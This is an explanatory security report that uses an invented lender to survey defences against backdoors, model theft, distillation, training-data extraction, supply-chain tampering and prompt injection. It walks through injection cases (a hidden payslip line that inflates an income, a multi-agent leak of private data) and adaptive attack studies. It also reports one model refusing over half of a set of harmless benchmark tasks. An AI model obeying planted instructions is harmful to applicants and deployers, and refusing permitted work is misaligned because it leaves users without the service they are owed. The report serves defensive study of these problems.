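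Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced work on a backdoor scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner gets a model to produce text, since the model may have memorised some of the poisoned data, and then looks for strings that behave like backdoor triggers. Microsoft claims the scanner keeps false alarms low, according to The Hacker News (2026).

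In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tried the scanner on four models with triggers. It flagged two and ranked the true trigger first for both. It flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behaviour had no trigger phrase, which isn't surprising, since it was looking for one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on one backdoored model, and only 1 of 512 short samples had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested only one model and one part of the method, but it suggests that the scanner will sometimes have very few relevant samples to work with.

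In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detectors. They assume the defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know what triggers it. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate strings and checked which ones produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

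That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate list, while a real defender would have to think of it. Testing 24,000 words is manageable, but those words make 576 million two-word phrases. Many harmless-looking strings also set off the bad behaviour in models with weak safeguards, so a hit doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

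They did notice a possible warning sign. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to ten points in some poisoned models while average performance hardly changed. However, they measured the change against a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which they assume a defender doesn't have.

Sun and colleagues built their own method for detecting poisoning that has no trigger phrase. In these attacks, the task itself sets off the behaviour, so a model might mention a particular country whenever someone asks it for a poem. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, finds the tasks on which the two differ most, and searches the answers for new words that recur.

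The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models from one family and 61 of 108 from another. In the first family, it succeeded on 45 of the 53 models where the attack worked at least 60% of the time, so most of the attacks it missed were weak. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. But the auditor needs access to the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

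The lender can't use most of this on its rented language model, because it has neither the weights nor the base model. But it can keep a set of payslips with known incomes and test every new version on them. That would catch a general decline in accuracy, though not a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the set.

The lender can also ask the model for reasons. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes asking a model that sorts text into categories for a short explanation, then checking whether the explanation matches the text, since it may not when a backdoor has changed the answer. An attacker who prepares for this check can still weaken it. In a simple version for the lender, the language model would quote the line where it found the income, and an ordinary program would check that the line exists and contains that figure. This would catch an income the model made up, but not one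 the applicant forged.

The lender can test its scoring model far more thoroughly because it owns the weights and the records. It can retrain the model without one employer's records, or without those that one staff member prepared, and see whose scores change. If 60 records from one employer are raising the scores of everyone who works there, someone should look at those records. The result doesn't prove poisoning, because honest records can have the same effect.

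Hu and colleagues think monitoring what an agent does is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger is, their backdoor works only if the agent can run the command. The lender's agent needs to send emails and update loan files, but it has no reason to run downloaded scripts. If its account can't run them, that backdoor fails even if nobody finds it.

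## Protecting the model from theft, copying and tampering

Clean training data doesn't protect a finished model. An attacker can steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by asking it questions, or get it to repeat private records from its training data. An attacker can also hide hostile code in the files and software packages that the model needs to run.

### Stealing the weights

To steal weights, an attacker has to read the storage that holds them or get into a machine running the model. That usually takes a staff account, either the attacker's own or a stolen one. The clearest sign of theft is a large transfer of data that nobody can explain. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying the model takes about 28 hours, which gives someone time to notice. The invented lender's scoring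 formula has only a dozen weights, which an engineer could copy by hand, so the lender has to control who can read them.

How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker its defences would probably stop.

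| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

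The higher levels are demanding for staff. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and watching for insider threats. For level 5 it adds completely isolated networks for training and research. A researcher on such a network can't look up an error message online or install a package without going through someone else. That gives researchers a motive to keep an unofficial copy of the weights somewhere more convenient, and one copy would undo most of the protection.

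Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced security measures aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited outgoing traffic. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, so it was weaker than RAND's level 3 on that point. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND's level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. These are targets for future models, so they don't show how secure Google's current models are. Both statements date from 2025, so a customer who depends on either company should ask for a current one and find out who checked it.

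The lender estimated that it would lose £600,000 if its scoring model were stolen, so no rational thief would spend $10 million to steal it. But the most likely thief is a former engineer, so the lender still needs some of the insider controls from level 3, such as closing old accounts, which doesn't inconvenience honest staff.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. The attacker needs only an account, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it. AI developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

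Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of carrying out such attacks on Claude. Anthropic claimed they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified them from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

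The campaign averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16,000,000 ÷ 24,000), so an average account would not have reached a cap of 1,000. With a cap of 100, the same campaign would have needed 160,000 accounts, and honest programmers would have hit the limit within an afternoon. Creating that many accounts may also be feasible. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a report of a CNBC story in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

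A provider can detect much more by linking accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. If 500 average accounts use the same payment card, a provider that groups them will see 335,000 exchanges from one customer.

Anthropic has since published more figures. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba in June. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in all. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's figures.

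| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | No dates given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 | Up to 860 |
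| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of passing on its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |

Most of these daily averages would look normal for one person at work. Alibaba's busiest day is an exception, and a daily limit might have caught it. Averages can also hide heavy users. In the February disclosure, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. A limit per account is worth having, but an attacker with enough accounts can stay under it.

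Attackers also try to hide the links. Anthropic says the Alibaba accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and that when it banned nearly 5,000 of them, the traffic moved to other accounts. Some companies instead buy transcripts from resellers who record their customers' conversations with Claude.

### What the defences cost honest customers

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) recommends looking for unusual patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company, and round-the-clock use with no idle periods. A firm that processes invoices overnight would match the last sign, so a provider should ask for an explanation before closing the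 account.

Identity checks make it harder to create thousands of accounts. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail them. It tightened verification for universities, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often used those routes, so honest people in those groups now face more checks. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training another model, but honest developers can no longer read the full reasoning when trying to find out why an answer was wrong.

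The agencies also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider could even move suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This makes stolen answers less valuable without alerting the attacker. But an honest customer under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing it. For a customer like the lender, an incorrect income figure could lead to a bad loan. A customer whose account is blocked will complain, so the provider learns of its mistake. If the provider secretly degrades the answers instead, it may never learn its false alarm rate.

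None of this stops copying completely, but Klein thinks slowing it is still worth the effort. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defences can't change the attackers' incentives, because companies that copy a model face no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. It proposes sanctions. The US government had already promised action, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

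### How strong is the evidence?

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts for distillation.

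Other critics think Anthropic is being hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that the company paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models. That is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about whether the campaigns happened.

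Several other organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI and Google reported extraction attempts on their own models in February, and a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The agencies' September advisory names six companies, including five of Anthropic's seven.

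The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, though it could have contributed to later versions.

Large-scale copying very probably took place, since companies that compete with each other describe the same methods. The exact counts are less certain because they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic wants tighter export controls on China. It is even harder to establish how much the copiers benefited. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. The number of exchanges doesn't show this either, because some of the answers may have been useless for training.

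### A query limit for the lender

Copying the invented lender's scoring model takes far fewer queries than copying Claude. Suppose the model multiplies 12 facts about the applicant by 12 weights and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + b

If the website shows exact scores, a fraud ring can submit 13 suitably varied applications and solve the resulting equations for the 13 unknowns. No practical query limit would prevent that, so the lender should show only whether it has provisionally approved the loan.

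The ring can still look for the point where a decision changes by taking an application that the lender approves and worsening one fact until the lender declines it. Halving the gap between the approved and declined values ten times locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of that gap (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Doing this for all 12 facts takes about 120 applications and reveals the formula's approval boundary. Hiding the score makes copying about nine times as much work, but honest applicants learn less about why the lender declined them. The lender can still give them the main reason without showing the score.

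The lender could then limit each person to three applications every 30 days, treating applications that share a phone number, bank account or device as possibly coming from one person. The ring would need 40 convincing identities to make its 120 applications in a month.

A price comparison website might send the lender 600 applications a day through a single connection. A limit of 100 a day per connection would turn away 500 of the website's customers daily. The lender could raise the website's limit to 900, but on an ordinary day that would leave 300 applications unused, more than enough for the ring. So the lender should require the website to pass on each applicant's identifying details, and limit each person to three applications across both routes. The website then has to collect more information, and its customers have to trust it with that information.

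A debt charity might also help dozens of clients apply from one office computer. This would look like a fraud ring to the lender's software, so staff should phone applicants who share a device before refusing any of them.

### Recovering private training data

Some attackers want the data a model was trained on. They only need to be able to ask the model questions, although having the weights makes the attack easier. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers recovered over 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data with about $200 worth of queries. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data instead.

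Signs of such an attack include strange, repetitive prompts and long answers that match training text word for word. A provider can block both, but a filter for copied text also blocks legitimate quotations. It's safer to remove private details before training, along with duplicate passages, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in the training data.

A lender's scoring model can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data, even though it doesn't produce text. Models often give more confident scores to records they were trained on, so someone who can compare scores might work out that a neighbour once borrowed from the lender.

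Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data by adding a controlled amount of random noise during training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in the data, seeing a model trained with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5%. The maximum is 73% with ε = 1 and over 99% with ε = 5. A supplier who promises differential privacy without giving a value for ε has therefore guaranteed little.

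The noise also makes the model less accurate. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy fell most for groups with few examples in the data. A lender that adds noise to protect its borrowers should therefore check whether its model makes more mistakes about applicants from small groups.

Applicants' payslips could also get into someone else's training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The requests contained confidential documents and working passwords. The lender can't tell from an answer which company's model produced it. The lender's contract should prohibit its language model supplier from training on applicants' documents or passing them to another company, and its staff should remove any details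 the model doesn't need.

### Tampered model files and software packages

An attacker who can publish or alter something the lender downloads doesn't need an account at the lender. AI systems depend on a lot of other people's software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 widely used open-source projects and found that together they brought in 11,508 packages. If each package independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of a hostile release in a year, a company using all of them would have about an 11% chance of encountering at least one that year.

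One documented case involved LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use language models from many companies. Early in 2026, attackers compromised software that LiteLLM's automated release system depended on. This let them publish a backdoored version of LiteLLM through the package's usual source, and it stole cloud passwords and other access keys from the machines of people who installed it.

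A model file can also contain malicious code. Python programmers often save models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Those instructions can run any command, so just loading the file can start an attack. Cesarano and Monperrus cite researchers who found about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code when loaded. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

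That still leaves the program that uses the numbers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hid a backdoor in the code that defines a model's structure. At one step in the calculation, the code adds an extra term:

new value = normal value + s × T(x)

T(x) is 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and s pushes the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Without the trigger the extra term is zero, so ordinary tests don't detect the attack. The attacker doesn't have to poison any training data.

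| Defence | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version: installing only an exact, recorded release | An automatic update to a hostile release | Hostile code already in the recorded release |
| Signature: a cryptographic mark from the publisher | Files that someone without the publisher's key has altered or forged | A hostile release that the publisher's own compromised system has signed |
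| Weights-only file format | Commands that run when the weights load | Hostile program code supplied alongside the weights; backdoors in the weights |

A company that had pinned an earlier LiteLLM release and its dependencies would not have installed the backdoored version automatically. A signature check would have caught it only if the project signed its releases with a key the attackers couldn't use. Pinning works best with a recorded hash of the approved file. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a matching hash can't show how a model was trained, because repeating the training doesn't produce exactly the same weights.

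The main warning signs are a release that doesn't match the project's public source code and a program that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar server. The lender could block outgoing connections to everything except its language model supplier and the few other services it uses. It could also keep unneeded passwords off the machine that runs the model, so that a malicious package could steal less.

Pinning delays security fixes along with hostile updates. The lender could wait a week before installing routine updates, in the hope that someone else discovers a bad release first. It could install urgent fixes the same day, after a second engineer checks them. If that check takes so long that engineers start installing packages on their own laptops, the lender will lose track of what it is running.

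## Protecting the interface from hidden instructions

An attacker who can't reach the weights or the software can still use prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the system reads. The invented lender accepts documents from anyone who wants a loan, so it can't avoid reading hostile ones.

### What happens to the payslip

Suppose the applicant who hid an instruction in white print actually earns £2,400 a month. The lender's software extracts the payslip's text and discards the colour, so the hidden line looks like any other in the prompt. If the language model follows it and reports an income of £9,000, the scoring model uses that figure, and the loan officer sees a good score beside a summary with the same false income. The officer would have to open the payslip and compare the figures to notice anything wrong.

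The lender's agent can do more damage, because an instruction in an incoming email might make it send out another applicant's file. Some defences stop unauthorised actions like this but don't prevent false answers like the one the payslip causes.

A loan officer who gets the language model to write a threatening letter to a borrower is jailbreaking it, which means getting output that its supplier forbids. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats the two as different problems. A model resists a jailbreak by refusing what its user asks. To resist an injection, it has to carry on with the user's task and ignore the document's instructions, even harmless ones. Training a model to recognise dangerous requests doesn't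 help much with the payslip, because a request to report an income of £9,000 isn't dangerous.

### Why a model can't simply ignore documents

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fix for SQL injection works because SQL's grammar lets a program tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

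The software that assembles a prompt can still put markers around the payslip to label it as data, and can prevent text in the payslip from passing as a marker. But the model receives the markers as more text, and only its training makes it give the marked part less authority. Ordinary code can therefore guarantee that the label is there, but not that the model will treat the payslip as data.

Some documents also contain requests that the lender wants to act on. An applicant might write to change their mailing address, and an officer might tell the agent to deal with the letter. The agent can't do this if it ignores every request in a document, but acting on such requests gives the document's writer some control over what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area.

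### Training the model to resist

A developer can train a model on documents with planted instructions, rewarding answers that follow the user and penalising answers that follow the planted instructions. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to preserve its other skills. But the original model obeyed planted instructions, so this penalty also discouraged the model from learning to ignore them.

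Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed what they compared the model with:

target behaviour on the injected document = original model's behaviour on the clean document

They also trained on stronger attacks, using a program that searched through up to 240 attempts per example. They tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. When an attacker had 800 tries per task, the attack success rate was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The model lost no noticeable ability on nine benchmarks.

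Of the four defences, this one causes the least lost work, but the 8.8% attack success rate may rise. Meta-SecAlign originally reported single-digit success rates, and later attacks raised them above 95%. The lender also can't retrain a model it rents, so it depends on its supplier for this defence.

Benchmarks may also fail to show how much security interferes with ordinary work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks when no attack was present. They suspect it recognised a well-known security test, in which case it might refuse far less outside tests.

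### Screening what the model reads

The lender's document filter is an example of screening. Its 5% false alarm rate delays useful work, because each applicant whose harmless document is stopped has to wait for a person to check it.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a screen that combined a list of suspicious patterns with a language model that judged whatever the list let through. Their automated attacker sent ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. It got past the screen in round 39, after nearly 400 attacks. In this test the attacker was the user, trying to extract passwords from the standing instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about instructions hidden in documents.

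Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector that perfectly separated attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks. But it missed 69% of the attacks in another set, and all of them once the attackers adapted to it. A detector that uses a language model has another weakness, because the model has to read the hostile text and may follow its instructions.

### Checking outputs and actions in ordinary code

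Deep and colleagues also tested a filter that blocked any reply containing passages from the standing instructions. The filter was an ordinary program, which nobody can talk into ignoring its rules, and it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they counted a leak only when a reply contained a secret or a stretch of the instructions word for word, the same thing the filter looked for. A reply that gave away a secret in altered form would have passed the filter without being counted. They also measured only leaks, so the experiment doesn't show how many legitimate replies the filter would block.

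Other programs check actions, such as Progent, an open-source tool that compares each action an agent proposes with rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security tools, tested it on a small open-weight model. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task, because a model writes and updates Progent's rules.

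They then wrote an attack aimed at that rule-writing model, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they think the attack may have been weak. The lender's agent does only a few things, so the lender could avoid the problem by having its own staff write the rules. One rule might be that the agent can email an applicant only at the address on file.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

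CaMeL, a design first published in 2025, divides the work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The reading model sees the documents but can't use any tools.

Suppose an officer asks the lender's agent to check whether an application includes a payslip and to request one if it doesn't. The planning model writes a program that fetches the documents, uses the reading model to check for a payslip, and sends a standard email if there isn't one. A hidden instruction can make the reading model give the wrong answer, so the applicant might get an unnecessary email or miss a necessary one. But the instruction can't add a step that sends out someone else's loan file.

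FIDES, a Microsoft design, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The planning model can pass untrusted text from one tool to another without reading it. If the model does read the text, the system treats all its later decisions as influenced by that text, and ordinary code blocks any action the policy forbids in that state. A separate model can also read a document and return only yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to put an instruction in the reply.

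Both designs stopped nearly all the attacks in tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which several agents work together. Across five models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In a separate set of industrial maintenance tests, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because CaMeL fixes its plan before seeing the data, so it can't add a step when a document requires one.

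Other measurements of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Progent completed 59 of the same 97 and let through 24 attacks. A buyer should therefore measure the loss on their own tasks with the model they plan to use.

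Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES with GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. There were 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. With these policies, it completed 52.5% of harmless banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. Many of those tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. The policies would also block the lender's agent from changing an address in response to a letter. The lender could let an officer approve such changes, although people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

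The table shows the main results. Testers wrote the "fixed" attacks in advance, while "adaptive" attackers change theirs in response to what the system does.

| Defence | Attacks | Measured protection | Loss of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (Chen and colleagues) | Adaptive, 800 tries per task | 8.8% success, against 78.8% for an earlier trained model | None noticeable on nine benchmarks |
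| Screening inputs (Deep and colleagues) | Adaptive, by the user | Broke in round 39 | Not measured |
| Output filter in code (Deep and colleagues) | Adaptive, by the user | No word-for-word leaks in 15,000 attacks | Not measured |
| Action rules in code (Narisetty and colleagues) | Fixed | Success from 25.8% to 4.2% | Tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% |
| CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Fixed | Success from 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points on average, on other tasks |
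| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | Fixed | Successful attacks from 152 to 0 | Banking tasks from 98.8% to 52.5% |

CaMeL and FIDES were tested against easier attacks than the trained model was, so the table can't show which defence is strongest. But their protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, which is a good reason to expect them to hold up better when attackers adapt.

Defenses such as CaMeL still have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it copied the database text into its request to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to an outsider. Sending the data separately from the request stopped every attack in their tests but reduced useful work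 by another 3.2 points on average.

FIDES depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a real organisation has to work out which fields an attacker could write to.

Under either design, the hidden line in the payslip can still make the reading model output £9,000, and the lender's software will pass that figure to the scoring model as planned. The lender could have an ordinary program compare the income with the salary payments on the applicant's bank statement. This would catch the false figure unless the applicant had altered the statement too. It would also flag honest people whose employers split their pay between two accounts, so someone would have to check those cases.

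### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Early tests of defences used fixed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues say that by mid-2025 these attacks no longer worked on the leading models. That date is approximate, since fixed attacks still succeeded 24.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, in the multi-agent tests without CaMeL. They never succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5, even without a defence.

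A fixed test can overstate a defence's strength because the designers may already know the attacks. In autumn 2025, a team led by Milad Nasr tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve, including several that screened inputs or trained the model to resist, and human attackers reached a rate of 100%.

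Models then improved against human attackers. Gray Swan Arena is a public competition in which people try to hijack AI agents. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were transfer attacks, developed on other models, so the low rate doesn't show how well a skilled person would do with a few weeks to attack one of the new models.

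### Google DeepMind's automated attackers

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues reported that automated attackers could still succeed. They assigned 16 AI agents to each attack, in eight teams of two. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries, up to 320 in total.

In each of 100 invented scenarios, a model was using tools to do a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attackers could add text to the last tool's reply. An attack succeeded if the model then used an unrelated tool with almost exactly the details the attackers wanted. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which attacks succeeded, calculated from the report's resistance rates.

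| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

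Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, would have looked invulnerable if the researchers had used only the weaker attacker. When copies of itself attacked it, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after the full 320. An attack success rate of zero therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the model.

Attackers also did better when they had more information. Gemini 3.8 Flash never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries when it couldn't see the target's reasoning, but succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could. In another test, the attackers started with no prepared strategies but kept a record of what worked from one scenario to the next. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 66% to 95%.

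The report probably overstates the danger to a finished product. The researchers chose harmless goals, such as recording a set of health readings, to test whether a model would obey the wrong person. A model that records false readings might still refuse to send out a loan file. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models. The attackers received a score after each try, with partial credit for getting close, whereas a fraudster who uploads a payslip would learn only whether the lender approved the loan.

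In a smaller test that was closer to normal use, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside protections on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios and at most 25 tries for each. They succeeded in 6 scenarios (7.5%). In the main experiment, the same attacking model beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries. The smaller test also had more harmful goals and fewer tries, so nobody can tell how much the outside protections contributed to the lower success rate.

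Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score well on general benchmarks, but even the weakest attacker in the report beat them in more than 90% of scenarios. This should worry anyone who runs those models without other defences. The report covers no OpenAI or Anthropic models.

### What zero successes can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much better result. Auto mode automatically checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instead of asking the user to approve each one. One check scans incoming material for planted instructions, and a second blocks risky actions. Both use models, so they don't offer the guarantees of ordinary code. In Anthropic's comparison, human reviewers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

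Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten tries at each. None of the 720 tries succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex programming agent with its automatic review on. OpenAI had released a new version of that review by the time Anthropic published, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

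Zero successes don't mean that the true rate is zero. If each try has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If all 720 tries are independent, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten tries at each scenario may be almost the same test repeated. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 4%.

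Older figures suggest that repeated tries aren't fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite results showing that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be about 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. Attacks evidently fail in some scenarios no matter how many times they are tried, so the bound for Trajectory Labs' test should be between 0.4% and 4%.

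The lender receives 240 documents with hidden instructions a year, and 36 of them currently change the income figure. If attacks on its system succeeded at the lower-bound rate, about one document a year would change the figure, and at the higher-bound rate about ten would. These figures are only illustrative, because Trajectory Labs tested programming agents, not a system that reads payslips.

Both bounds also hold only if future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the newer models it tested. Google DeepMind's results show how much adapting attacks can matter. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with auto mode off, so most of the resistance must have come from the models.

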